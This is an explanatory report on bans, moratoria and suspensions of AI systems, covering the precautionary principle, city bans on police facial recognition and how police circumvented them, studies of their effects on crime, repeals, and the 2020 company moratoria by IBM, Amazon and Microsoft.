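# Bans and Suspensions of AI Systems, and What They Show About Restricting Frontier Models

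## What counts as a precautionary restriction on AI

Since 2018, governments, regulators and companies have repeatedly stopped artificial intelligence systems before anyone had established how much harm the systems did. Several American cities barred their police from using facial recognition. State officials took self-driving cars off the road after crashes, Italy's data protection authority halted OpenAI's ChatGPT for about a month, and in June 2026 the US government forced two of the most capable AI models offline. These cases are the closest thing to a track record on whether governments should restrict the most advanced models, but they involve quite different kinds of restriction.

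A precautionary restriction limits a technology before anyone has proved or fully measured its harm. Such restrictions on AI have taken five main forms.

| Kind of stop | Who usually imposes it | Is the system already in use? | End date | Condition for lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | A legislature or city council | Sometimes | None | None |
| Moratorium | A legislature, or the company itself | Sometimes | A set date, or an event such as a new law | The event, where the halt depends on one |
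| Suspension | A regulator | Yes | Usually none | The operator meets set terms, or an inquiry ends |
| Permit suspension | The agency that licenses the system | Yes, at least in tests | Usually none | The agency restores the licence |
| Launch delay | The company | No | Rarely one | The company answers the regulator's objection, or stops expecting one |

A permit suspension is easier to impose than an ordinary suspension, because the system needs a permit to run lawfully and the agency only has to withdraw it. A launch delay may not involve an order. The company keeps a product out of a market because a regulator has objected or because it expects a regulator to object.

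The public uses "ban" and "moratorium" more loosely than the table defines them. In 2019 San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, passed laws against their own agencies' use of facial recognition. The ABA Journal's *As facial recognition software becomes more ubiquitous* called these laws bans, while Catherine Crump, who directs a technology law clinic at Berkeley, referred to a moratorium in the same article. San Francisco's law was a ban as the table defines it, and some residents objected to it for that reason. Frank Noto of Stop Crime SF, a community group, told the journal that "we favor a moratorium rather than a ban", because a permanent prohibition would rule out uses such as finding a kidnap victim or a lost person with dementia.

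The supervisors could repeal their ban at any time, so "permanent" overstates it. A ban differs from a moratorium or a suspension in who has to act. A ban stays in place until people who want the technology back win a vote, while a moratorium with an end date expires unless people who want to extend it win one. Under a suspension, the operator has some control over the timing because it can work quickly to meet the conditions.

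### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

Lawyers and philosophers have debated decisions of this kind for decades under the name of the precautionary principle, which developed in environmental policy. The standard wording of its weak form comes from Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), in which governments agreed that where damage may be serious or irreversible, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to put off cost-effective measures. Governments still have to choose which measure to take, and the term "cost-effective" allows them to reject a measure they decide costs too much.

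The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead with an activity. The *Wingspread Statement*, its best-known version, takes this position and calls for precautionary measures even where scientists have not fully established cause and effect. It came from a conference held at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in January 1998 under the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), an American advocacy group. According to SEHN, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors took up the principle in June 2003, sixteen years before the board voted on facial recognition.

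The two forms differ greatly when applied to an AI model. Under the weak form, a regulator may restrict a model without proof that it is dangerous. Under the strong form, the developer may not release the model until it has shown that the model is safe, however long that takes.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper on states' duty to regulate AI, supports the strong form of the precautionary principle with an argument first made about nuclear tests. Judge Weeramantry of the International Court of Justice argued in 1995 that the party that creates a threat often holds most of the information about it. The paper adds that AI developers should fully understand the threat from their products before they sell them. This requirement is not evidence that developers do understand the threat, so the argument is weaker for AI than it first looks. The paper also describes a milder reading,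 on which the principle permits precautionary regulation without requiring it. A state could use that reading to defend itself against claims under international economic law.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Precautions & nature* that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid the steps they require, because regulation creates risks of its own. For example, a regulator who grounds driverless taxis leaves more human drivers on the road, and they haven't been proved safe either. Critics also make a wider complaint, that the weak form of the principle is true but trivial and the strong form is incoherent. The philosopher Daniel Steel called this the dilemma objection in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. Some defenders answer that the principle should apply only above a fixed threshold of evidence, but Steel pointed out that the contradiction remains whenever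 the side effects of the precaution pass the same threshold.

The philosopher Per Sandin also replied, arguing that a precaution is always against some particular danger. In his view, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics before an operation takes a precaution against infection, and the spread of resistant bacteria is a separate matter. Steel objected that nothing justifies leaving resistance out of the decision, and his argument seems stronger. Steel hoped to solve the problem with proportionality, the idea that a precaution should match the size of the risk, but he thought its defenders had stated it too vaguely to do so.

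The weak form of the precautionary principle has been disputed in court, which makes the charge that it is trivial less convincing. In May 1998 the European Court of Justice ruled on a ban on British beef exports, which European officials had imposed to stop the spread of BSE, or mad cow disease. Exporters disputed that institutions could protect human health before the reality and seriousness of a risk were fully apparent, but the court held that they could.

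### The European Commission's tests

The European Commission tried to turn the precautionary principle into a procedure in its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). It offered the text as general guidance and had the environment and human, animal and plant health in mind, so anyone who applies it to AI is arguing by analogy.

Officials begin by identifying a potentially dangerous effect. They then obtain a scientific evaluation, as complete as possible, and the principle comes into play only if that evaluation leaves the risk too uncertain to determine. Whether to act at all is then a political choice, and the Commission accepted that doing nothing may be the right one. If officials do act, the measure should pass six tests:

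- It is proportional to the level of protection that the society has chosen, and does not aim at zero risk.
- It does not discriminate: comparable situations get the same treatment unless there are objective grounds for a difference.
- It is consistent, in scope and nature, with measures already in force in equivalent areas where the scientific data are complete.
- It rests on a comparison of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, in the short and the long term, and the comparison covers more than money.
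- Officials review it as new scientific evidence arrives.
- It can assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence.

The European Commission wrote that a total ban may be disproportionate in some cases and the only possible response in others, and it asked officials to consider less restrictive alternatives that protect equally well. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the European Union's official summary, gives stopping a product's distribution and ordering its withdrawal as examples of what the principle allows, and both measures are similar to a suspension.

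Fixed-term moratoria fit the review test poorly. The Commission made a measure's provisional status depend on the growth of knowledge and expressly not on a time limit, but a one-year moratorium ends after a year whether or not anybody has learned anything. A ban that nobody is obliged to review fits the test no better.

The European Commission's position on the burden of proof was between those of the Rio Declaration and the Wingspread Statement. Legislators had already reversed the burden for medicines, pesticides and food additives, whose makers must do the scientific work before they may sell them. For other products, users or public authorities may have to demonstrate the danger. The Commission was willing to shift that duty to producers case by case but refused to make the shift a general rule.

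### Precaution and reaction

A stop on an AI system can be precautionary even if it followed an incident, as many did. *The Precautionary Principle and the Concept of Precaution* (Sandin, 2004) defines an action as precautionary with respect to an undesirable outcome if three conditions hold. First, the agent acts in order to prevent the outcome. Second, the agent does not believe that the outcome is very probable without the action. Third, the agent has good reasons, by an external standard, for thinking that the outcome might happen, that the action will help, and that the outcome is not close to certain without it. A guest who brings a fire extinguisher to a party as part of a costume fails the first condition, even if the extinguisher later puts out a fire, because the guest did not bring it to prevent one.

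A regulator that stops an AI system after one crash or data breach can therefore be both reacting to that event and taking a precaution against another. The first event gives it reason to think that another might follow.

The line is harder to draw if a driverless taxi injures a pedestrian, the company traces the accident to a software fault and corrects it in every car within a week, and the regulator suspends the permit anyway. The suspension is hardly precautionary with respect to a repeat of that accident, since the regulator has little reason to expect one. It may still be precautionary with respect to undiscovered faults, if the accident exposed poor testing. But if the regulator acted because the company was slow to hand over its records, the suspension is at least partly a penalty, and to that extent it fails Sandin's condition about intention. If the company had left the fault uncorrected,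 so that another injury was nearly certain, the suspension would fall outside the definition because stopping a near-certain harm is ordinary prevention.

A regulator can have all of these motives for a single order. For each case, it is useful to ask which future harm the regulator meant to prevent and how sure the regulator was that it would happen.

### Frontier models, and what there is to restrict

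A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached at the time. This is a working definition, and *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) notes that no agreed one exists. Some definitions, such as the one in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), use capability alone. That definition sets no fixed threshold for size or computing power and includes agents and robots built on such models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines "near" as no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability benchmarks. Under that definition, a model can be at the frontier when a government restricts it but fall behind before the dispute ends.

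Legislators have preferred to set thresholds by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *California SB 53* (2025), as published in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. The European Union's AI Act sets it at 10^25. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains that the EU law presumes a general-purpose model above that figure has "high-impact capabilities", which the paper reads as a necessary but not sufficient condition for systemic risk. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would exceed the European threshold but not the Californian one.

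Restrictions based on capability address what people actually worry about, but nobody can test a model's capabilities until it exists. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, which matters if the aim is to stop the training. However, compute thresholds become outdated as training methods improve, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) acknowledges even though it favours them.

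Restrictions also differ in what they stop. A city that bars its police from using facial recognition restricts a use, and the software stays on sale to everyone else. An authority that blocks a chatbot in one country restricts a product. A restriction on development stops people from training a model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes an international "pause button" that would do this.

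California's legislators listed development, storage, use and deployment separately when they defined catastrophic risk. Under their act, a company deploys a model only when it makes the model available to a third party for a primary purpose other than developing or evaluating it. A company has therefore not deployed a model that only its own staff use. An order that banned only deployment would let the company keep using such a model internally, so any danger that does not depend on outside customers would remain. Nearly all past bans and suspensions of AI restricted a use or a product, so they are only indirect evidence about proposals to halt development.

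### What makes a past case a precedent

People who call one of these cases a precedent may mean that it has legal authority, is an example others can follow, or is evidence about what restrictions do.

The beef ruling carried legal authority in later cases. About ten weeks after the judgment, the European Court of First Instance cited the same passage in another consumer health case, and in 1999 that court's president confirmed the position. A city ordinance has legal authority only inside the city, and a company's decision to pause its own product has none, though it may matter in other ways.

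An existing restriction shows that officials can impose one and gives others a text to copy. By the autumn of 2019, three cities had banned government use of facial recognition, and the ABA Journal reported that Massachusetts and Michigan were considering at least a pause, though no law required either state to follow the cities.

Evidence about a stop's consequences is the hardest to get. It covers whether the harm fell, what losses the stop caused, and whether substitution occurred, meaning that the restricted use continued through another supplier, agency, tool or place. Judging any of this requires some idea of what would have happened without the stop. Suspending one chatbot in one country for a few weeks can provide some evidence about losses and evasion, but almost none about rare catastrophes.

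A case that is strong in one sense may be worthless in another. The Commission's consistency test is demanding because it compares a new precaution with measures in areas where the scientific data are complete, and few restrictions on AI come from such areas.

### The main cases since 2018

| Date | Actor | Kind of stop | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Governor of Arizona | Suspension of Uber's self-driving tests | Open-ended; Uber closed its Arizona programme in May 2018 |
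| 2019 | San Francisco, Somerville and Oakland | Bans on city use of facial recognition | No end date |
| June 2020 | Amazon | Moratorium on police use of its facial recognition software | One year, then extended without a date |
| March 2023 | Italy's data protection authority | Suspension of ChatGPT | About four weeks |
| June 2023 | Google, after Ireland's data protection authority objected | Launch delay of the Bard chatbot in the EU | About a month |
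| October 2023 | California Department of Motor Vehicles | Permit suspension of Cruise's driverless taxis | Open-ended; driverless service never resumed |
| June 2024 | Meta, after a request from Ireland's data protection authority | Launch delay of the Meta AI assistant in the EU | About nine months |
| June 2026 | US government | Order that took two frontier models offline | No fixed term |
| 2026 | Frontier developers | Moratoria on parts of their own work | Varied by company |

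## City bans on facial recognition by police and public agencies

Facial recognition software compares a face in one picture with a database of named photographs and returns the closest matches. Police typically start with a still from a security camera and search mugshots or driving licence photos for the same person. On 14 May 2019, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted to ban the police and nearly all other city departments from using the software. Catherine Stefani cast the only vote against, saying that amendments had not answered her questions about public safety (VentureBeat, 2019). San Francisco was the first American city to pass such a ban, and about twenty cities and counties have passed one since.

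### What San Francisco's ordinance forbids

The original text, which the Tenth Amendment Center reproduced, made it unlawful for any department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" facial recognition technology or any information obtained from it. A department could not buy the software or log in to somebody else's, and an officer could not accept a name from someone else who had used it. The San Francisco Administrative Code defines the technology broadly, as any automated or semi-automated process that helps to identify or verify a person from the face, so a search still counts if a human analyst picks the final match.

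The San Francisco Board of Supervisors narrowed the ban within months. Read literally, the first version outlawed any city phone with face unlock. In December 2019 the board limited the wording to technology on "City-issued" software, products and devices. Under the city's current Administrative Code, a department may own a device with facial recognition if the manufacturer installed the feature, nobody can delete it, nobody uses it and the city did not buy the device for that purpose.

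The new wording created a possible loophole, because a neighbouring police force runs its searches on its own software, not on anything San Francisco issued. But another clause suggests that asking another force for results is illegal. Under it, a department that receives facial recognition results by accident does not break the law, provided it did not ask for them and logs them in its annual surveillance report. The requirement not to ask would make little sense if asking were lawful, and the police department has itself accepted that asking is a violation.

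Departments do much of the checking themselves. Any department that has the technology must certify its own compliance every year and post the certificate online. A second 2019 ordinance from the San Francisco Board of Supervisors called for the city's services auditor to audit surveillance technology each year. However, the auditor compares how each technology is used with a policy the supervisors have approved, and a forbidden technology has no approved policy.

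The ordinance applies only to the city government. Shops, landlords and private citizens in San Francisco can still use facial recognition, and so can federal agencies. The ban also exempts federally regulated facilities at the city's airport and port. The federal exemption matters because federal agencies regularly use the technology. Fortune (2019) reported that in 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the FBI for not disclosing how much it used facial recognition. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) cites a government count of about 60,000 searches by seven federal law enforcement agencies between 2018 and April 2023.

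In March 2024, San Francisco voters approved Proposition E, which gave the police more freedom to adopt surveillance tools. SFist (2024) reported that the measure allows police drones equipped with facial recognition, but the text is less clear. The city's surveillance chapter, which contains the ban, no longer applies to police drones or public safety cameras if the chapters governing them provide for that exemption. But the ban opens with a clause that overrides the rest of its chapter, and a lawyer could use that clause to argue either that the ban still covers these devices or that it doesn't.

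### How the bans spread

Somerville, Massachusetts, passed its ban in late June 2019, and Oakland passed one the same year. Massachusetts came to have more local bans than any other state. Taliaferro (2025), in *Facing the Facts*, an undergraduate economics thesis at the University of Virginia, counted eight there between June 2019 and December 2021, including those in Boston, Cambridge and Worcester.

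The largest group of bans came in 2020, after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May. In June the New York Times described the false arrest of a Black man in Detroit, the first known to be linked to facial recognition. Amazon stopped selling its facial recognition software to police at about the same time. Also in June, Austin's city council banned the technology in a resolution that also restricted tear gas and chokeholds, and Boston's council voted for a ban on 24 June. Jackson, Mississippi, and Portland, Maine, followed in August.

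San Francisco had therefore acted a year before the public knew of any such arrest, while the city councils that acted in 2020 were also responding to a known harm.

Portland, Oregon, passed the widest ban in September 2020. It covers the police as well as restaurants, shops and other private places open to the public. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021) reported that Amazon spent $12,000 lobbying the city over the measure, the first time it had lobbied there, and that a business association asked for exceptions for airlines, banks, hotels, retailers, concert venues and amusement parks. The city made one exception, for anyone who must use the technology to comply with federal, state or local law.

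The most recent dated count, reported in the Washington Post in May (MacMillan, 2024), is from the Security Industry Association, a trade group. It listed 21 cities or counties, and the state of Vermont, that had voted to prohibit police use of facial recognition. Biometric Update, a trade publication, reports a similar total: about 18 cities had bans by the end of 2020, five more passed them in 2021, and none did in 2022 or 2023.

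### Errors, and the objection to surveillance that works

San Francisco's supervisors wrote in the ban's findings that facial recognition would worsen racial injustice and threaten people's ability to live without constant government monitoring. The first concern depends largely on how often the software is wrong and about whom, but the second would remain even if the software made no mistakes.

*Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, provided much of the evidence on error. It tested commercial software that classifies faces as male or female. The software misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. These figures measure errors in classifying gender, though people often cite them as rates of mistaken identity. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, ran tests closer to what police do and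 reported in 2019 that facial recognition was less accurate for people of colour.

Facial recognition has become very accurate on good photographs. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) lists error rates below 0.1% and concludes that, with high-quality images, it outperforms many traditional forensic methods. But police often lack such images. The paper reproduces dark, blurred, low-resolution pictures from the Philadelphia police's public appeals, with faces turned away from the camera. It warns that the technology's reputation for accuracy can mislead officers.

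Searching a larger database also produces more false matches. Suppose a program wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. A search through ten million photographs would still return about ten strangers, and if the culprit is not in the database, every match would be wrong. An officer then has to choose among the candidates, so the result also depends on human judgement.

In 2018 the British campaign group Big Brother Watch reported that 95% of UK police facial recognition matches had misidentified people, a figure that *Understanding bias in facial recognition technologies* (2020) repeats. Even good software can produce such a high share of false matches when it scans a crowd for a few wanted people, because nearly everyone who walks past the camera is innocent.

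By May 2024, seven people in the United States had sued over wrongful arrests involving facial recognition, and six of them were Black. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) put the number above a dozen in April 2026, according to the press list on Ban the Scan's campaign site, *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*. These counts include only known cases, since police seldom mention a facial recognition search in their reports and prosecutors in most places need not tell defendants about it. The total cannot show whether the software is getting worse, because more police forces now use it and more people know to look for its use.

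Another argument concerns surveillance, which becomes more powerful as accuracy improves. In 2019 the ACLU said that face surveillance would "suppress civic engagement" and change how people exist in public, as FindLaw reported. Stanley (2026), in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, written for the ACLU, explains that a network of cameras with live recognition can alert police when somebody on a watch list passes, find every recording of a named person, reconstruct that person's movements over several weeks, and show whom they meet. The fewer people such a system misses at a demonstration, the more complete a list police have of who attended.

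Better accuracy therefore answers the objection about errors but strengthens the one about surveillance. If errors were the only concern, a moratorium until the software passes a test on realistic police images would be enough. No test result could justify lifting a restriction meant to prevent surveillance, although a council could reasonably forbid live tracking and still allow a search for one suspect in one photograph.

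Opponents of the bans reply that the alternatives have faults too. A Hoover Institution essay argues that complaints about privacy and racial error probably fail a "Compared to what?" test. This resembles Sunstein's point about the risks of precaution. It has force against the complaint about error, since officers without the software may depend more on eyewitnesses, who also make mistakes. The argument is weaker on surveillance, because no older method lets a few officers follow a whole city's population at once. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued in 2019 that good oversight would be enough. There is some reason to doubt that, since several police departments did not obey even a clear ban.

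### How police got around the bans

Some bans allowed police to use results from facial recognition software run by others from the start. The Markup examined 17 bans in January 2021 and found that officials in six cities had said police could still receive such results. Police in Easthampton, Massachusetts, said they could accept results from other agencies but not from businesses. Northampton's police chief said both were allowed, and a police spokesman in Madison, Wisconsin, said officers could use results provided by businesses.

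Pittsburgh's ordinance expressly exempted technology operated by other government bodies. Ricky Burgess, a council member, voted for it under protest and called it "window dressing", because the city's police were already using facial recognition through the state. Lawyers sometimes disagreed with the police about what a ban allowed. An ACLU lawyer argued that Northampton's ban forbids spending any resources on facial recognition, including staff time, and so rules out asking others for results.

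Police in San Francisco and Austin went further and asked outside agencies for searches that the rules forbade. MacMillan's investigation relied on police documents, some from public records requests and some from confidential sources. In San Francisco, two officers asked outside agencies for at least five searches in 2020 and 2021, to identify suspects in a robbery, an aggravated assault and stabbings. None returned a match. The department disclosed the five cases in the annual report that the ordinance requires, and its spokesman agreed that the searches broke the law. The city imposed no penalty.

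Austin's council had tried to close this loophole by forbidding staff to use information obtained from the technology. But its police received the results of at least 13 searches from police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away that had a contract with Clearview AI. Clearview's database holds billions of pictures from social media and other websites. Austin officers explicitly asked for a search at least six times between May 2022 and January 2024. In at least seven other cases, Leander's police sent results without a clear request. One Leander officer ran most of the searches, and Austin detectives shared his name with each other. Some of the searches appear to have found the right person, and at least two of the men they pointed to were awaiting trial when MacMillan wrote.

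Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney, alleged that the police commonly used a less visible method, sending pictures of suspects to forces around the Bay Area and waiting for one of them to run a search unasked. The police department called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". But in at least one case, in 2020, a regional intelligence centre answered a San Francisco police bulletin with a name from its own facial recognition software, although the police said that officers had already recognised the suspect.

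These numbers are minimums, since an officer who breaks a ban has little reason to record it, but they are still small. According to campaigners, New York police, who were under no ban, ran more than 22,000 searches between 2016 and 2019. New York has about ten times San Francisco's population, which explains only a little of the gap. The ban probably stopped most routine use in San Francisco, but nobody can say how much of the remaining gap is due to it without a count of the city's searches before 2019.

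Detroit reduced police use of facial recognition without banning it. After a legal settlement tightened the rules, police used the technology nine times in a year, 91% less than in 2023, according to BridgeDetroit. They could still use it for violent crimes, and the department publishes figures that outsiders can track.

The EFF, a digital rights group that supports bans, thinks their effectiveness depends largely on their wording. It says the most effective bans define the technology broadly, let any resident sue over violations, and limit what police can do with information they receive by accident. Austin's experience suggests the right to sue matters most, because a rule against using such information had little effect while nobody outside the police was checking.

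### Effects on crime and arrests

No study appears to have isolated what a ban does to crime or arrests. Taliaferro's thesis is the most direct attempt. It uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in crime in places with bans to the change over the same years in places without them. The data cover 293 Massachusetts cities and towns, eight of which had bans, from 2017 to 2023.

Taliaferro found no statistically significant change in eleven of the twelve crime categories. The exception was damage to property, which rose by about 4.2 incidents a month per 100,000 people, from an average of about 10 before the bans. That result is weak, because its 95% confidence interval runs from a small fall to a rise of 9.2, and it is significant only at the looser 10% level. With twelve categories, chance alone would produce about one result significant at that level.

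A second method, better suited to bans that began at different times, produced different results. In its monthly version, the effect on property damage was no longer significant, and robbery fell by 3.3 incidents a month, which is hard to believe because the cities with bans had averaged only 2.6 a month beforehand. The thesis also gives two dates for Springfield's ban, a year apart. Several of the bans began shortly before or during the pandemic, which changed crime everywhere.

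The police in at least three of the eight cities, Boston, Northampton and Easthampton, may also have kept some access through other agencies, so the thesis may have measured the effect of a partial restriction. Its author concluded that police should stop using the technology until there is better evidence that it works. The estimates are too imprecise to support that conclusion or its opposite, since they are consistent with the bans causing a good deal of extra crime or none.

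Research on cities that adopted facial recognition is more extensive, but its findings conflict. *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025) followed 268 cities from 1997 to 2020 and linked adoption to lower rates of homicide and felony violence, with larger reductions in cities that adopted early. It found no added racial disparity in arrests for violent offences. In *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests*, Johnson, Johnson and colleagues compared 1,136 cities in 2016 and found that police use was associated with higher arrest rates for Black people and lower rates for white people.

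Both findings could be true, because the first concerns violent offences and the second concerns arrests more widely. The study of 268 cities has the stronger design, since it follows the same places over time. If it is right, a ban could lead to more deaths. But the effect of adopting a tool only roughly predicts the effect of giving it up, particularly where police had hardly used it or can still borrow it from a neighbouring force.

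The benefit of the bans is also hard to measure. A ban should prevent some wrongful arrests, but so few cases are known nationwide that nobody could detect a reduction in one city. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* found that researchers cannot yet tell how fast the use of facial recognition is growing relative to the harm it does.

### Repeals and lapses

Virginia and New Orleans reversed their restrictions in 2022, when crime had become a bigger political concern than police misconduct. Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022) also cites increased lobbying by the software's developers.

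| Place | Restriction | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| California | Moratorium on facial recognition with police body cameras, 2019 | Lapsed |
| Virginia | Ban on use by local police, 2021 | Ended in July 2022 |
| New Orleans | Ban, December 2020 | Relaxed in July 2022 |
| San Francisco | Ban, May 2019 | In force, with amendments |
| Boston; Portland, Oregon; Minneapolis | Bans, 2020 and 2021 | In force |
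| Milwaukee | Moratorium by the police department, February 2026 | In force |

Virginia's ban on local police use of facial recognition lasted about a year. Legislators replaced it with guidelines that were mostly subjective and allowed broad police use, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition moratoriums, bans and un-bans wash across the United States*.

California's restriction ended differently. The New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Slowing Down Artificial Intelligence in Policing* (2026) describes it as a temporary moratorium, so supporters had to win another vote to keep it. Campaigners who wanted a full ban later opposed A.B. 1814, a bill that would have regulated police use of facial recognition, because they thought its safeguards were too weak.

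New Orleans had the longest dispute. Its council unanimously banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020, when crime was low. By July 2022 killings had reached numbers last seen in the mid-2000s, and the council voted 4 to 2 to let police use it to investigate 39 listed crimes, as Insurance Journal (2022) reported. Mayor LaToya Cantrell welcomed the change as a step towards public safety. The ACLU of Louisiana responded that there was no evidence it would reduce violence.

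The first official figures suggested that little had changed, but they left out a much larger operation. They showed that between October 2022 and July 2023 police used facial recognition 13 times, got possible names in five cases, judged two of those to be bad matches, and made no arrests. For about two years, until the Washington Post exposed the practice in 2025, officers also received live alerts from Project NOLA, a private network of some 5,000 cameras run by a former police officer, Bryan Lagarde. Newer cameras in the network recognise faces and send an alert when somebody on a watch list walks past. The alerts contributed to dozens of arrests, even though the 2022 ordinance forbade using the technology as a surveillance tool.

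Shortly before the Post published its report, police said they would suspend the alerts, according to The Marshall Project (2025), which also reports that supporters credit the network with a sharp drop in crime. The city council then considered what would have been the country's first law approving live facial recognition, but declined to pass it.

The suspension may have had little effect in practice. Stanley describes emails that a privacy researcher obtained through public records requests. They show officers still sending photos to Lagarde in November 2025 to locate suspects. Stanley admits that he has no proof of anything later, and he works for an organisation that campaigns against the technology, but the officers' own emails are strong evidence for the period they cover. The police department dismissed the researcher's complaints, saying that sending a request to Project NOLA was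 not a "use" of facial recognition. San Francisco's wording leaves less room for that defence, because it covers access and information as well as use.

A local campaigner writes in an opinion article, The Lens' *It is time for New Orleans to pause on surveillance technology* (2026), that nobody has faced consequences. In another article from the same month, The Lens' *Recognition is powerful. Accountability is even more powerful* (2026), a charity worker says that facial recognition led a casino to give police false information linking him to a crime. If his account is right, the error began with a private company, and most city bans would not have prevented it.

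### The position in late 2026

Most of the bans still stand, but the count of 21 cities and counties is more than two years old. Ban the Scan, a campaign for bans in New York, lists four state bills and two city bills, none of which has become law. State legislatures have mostly chosen limits rather than bans. *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance* (Laperruque, 2025) reports that fifteen states had laws restricting police use by the end of 2024.

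The clearest recent addition is Milwaukee, where the police chief acted without being ordered to. At a public meeting on 5 February 2026, police leaders told the city's Fire and Police Commission that they were still asking other agencies to run searches, without any written procedure of their own. Residents testified for more than three hours, and commissioners discussed ordering the chief to stop (Jannene, 2026, *Facing Pushback, MPD Halts Use of Facial Recognition Technology*). The next day the department announced what it called a voluntary moratorium and issued a directive banning all use by its members. Its statement still described the technology as useful (quoted in full in Morales and Gutierrez, 2026, *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee*). A later chief could presumably withdraw the directive without a vote. As of September, cases involving past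 searches were still going through the courts (Blake, 2026, *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers in Milwaukee's criminal justice system*).

In August 2026, San Francisco's police began a three-year, $198,000 contract for BriefCam, software that searches thousands of hours of video for a person or vehicle. Cybernews' *San Francisco wants to police its people with Israeli-made tech* reported that the city's version has no facial recognition but can follow a person over time and filter footage by physical traits. Omitting facial recognition partly addresses the objection about error, since the software does not put a name to a face. It does much less to address the objection about surveillance, because police can still trace where somebody went and may learn their name in another way.

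Police use of facial recognition has grown nationwide despite the bans. In 2020, police in 54 of 268 sampled cities (20%) used it. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* estimates that 32% of jurisdictions used it in 2025, with a range of 25% to 56%.

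## Company moratoria on selling facial recognition to police

In June 2020, about two weeks after George Floyd's murder, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced limits on their own sales of facial recognition to police, all within four days. City bans, by contrast, restrict police use of the technology. No law required the companies' commitments, so each company chose its own wording, and the differences mattered later.

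### What the three companies promised

IBM was the first company to withdraw. On 8 June its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to five Democratic members of Congress about police reform and told them that IBM "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software" (IBM, 2020). He said the company also opposed the use of any vendor's technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. IBM set no date or condition for offering the software again, and called for a "national dialogue" on whether police should use facial recognition at all. Axios reported that IBM would keep supporting existing clients, according to ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*.

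Amazon followed on 10 June with a two-paragraph statement, *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*. Rekognition is an Amazon cloud service that analyses images and video and can also compare faces. Amazon exempted organisations such as Thorn and the International Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which use the service to find trafficking victims and missing children. It hoped that a year "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules".

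The next day, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told an online conference that the company would not sell facial recognition to US police departments "until we have a national law in place grounded in human rights" (Los Angeles Times, *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police*, 2020). He added that Microsoft was not supplying the technology to any US police department at the time.

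| Company | What it stopped | Stated end | Exceptions | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Sales of "general purpose" facial recognition to anyone | None | Support for existing clients | Won a British government biometrics contract in 2023 |
| Amazon | Police use of its facial recognition | One year | Groups looking for trafficking victims and missing children | Extended without a date in May 2021; in force in May 2026 |
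| Microsoft | Sales to US police departments | A national law | None stated | In force in May 2026 |

IBM's withdrawal was the closest to a ban, since it had no end date or conditions. Amazon and Microsoft announced moratoria. Google had publicized its policy less, but AI Business reported that the company had not sold facial recognition to law enforcement since 2018.

### Waiting for Congress

Amazon and Microsoft both linked their moratoria to legislation. Microsoft would not sell to police without a law, so its moratorium would last until Congress passed one. Amazon set an end date and hoped Congress would act before then, but if it didn't, the moratorium would end unless Amazon renewed it.

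It was reasonable to hope for federal rules in June 2020, when Democrats in Congress had just introduced the Justice in Policing Act, a broad police reform bill. Padilla, an IBM vice president, later urged Congress to pass it. But according to Michigan Public (2020), the bill's limits on facial recognition applied to federal officers. City and county police would still have had no general federal rules, so it is unclear whether the bill, which never became law, would have met Microsoft's condition.

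By May 2021 Congress had passed no rules on police facial recognition and did not appear close to passing any, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon extends police facial recognition moratorium*. On 18 May, a few weeks before its one-year moratorium was due to end, Amazon extended it "until further notice". The company gave no reason, Agence France-Presse reported in Courthouse News.

The moratorium still appears in the service terms that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, published in May 2026. The clause no longer mentions Congress and sets no date or condition for ending the halt. That makes it closer to a ban than to the moratorium Amazon first announced, although Amazon can end it at any time by editing the terms.

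Microsoft has kept both its restriction and its condition. The May 2026 version of Microsoft's *What is the Azure Face service?* still prohibits US police departments from using the company's facial recognition, and prohibits other customers from letting them use it. Anyone who sets up the service must agree to this. The wording of the condition has changed slightly. Smith asked for a "national law", while the current text requires "strong regulation, grounded in human rights". A state law could arguably meet the new condition, but Microsoft has not yet accepted one.

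Amazon's moratorium shows two problems with a condition that depends on a legislature. The company cannot meet the condition itself, as an operator can under a suspension, so it may wait forever. The condition is also vague enough that the company decides when it has been met. Amazon might have accepted a federal law that only required police to keep records as "appropriate rules", and nobody outside the company could have appealed.

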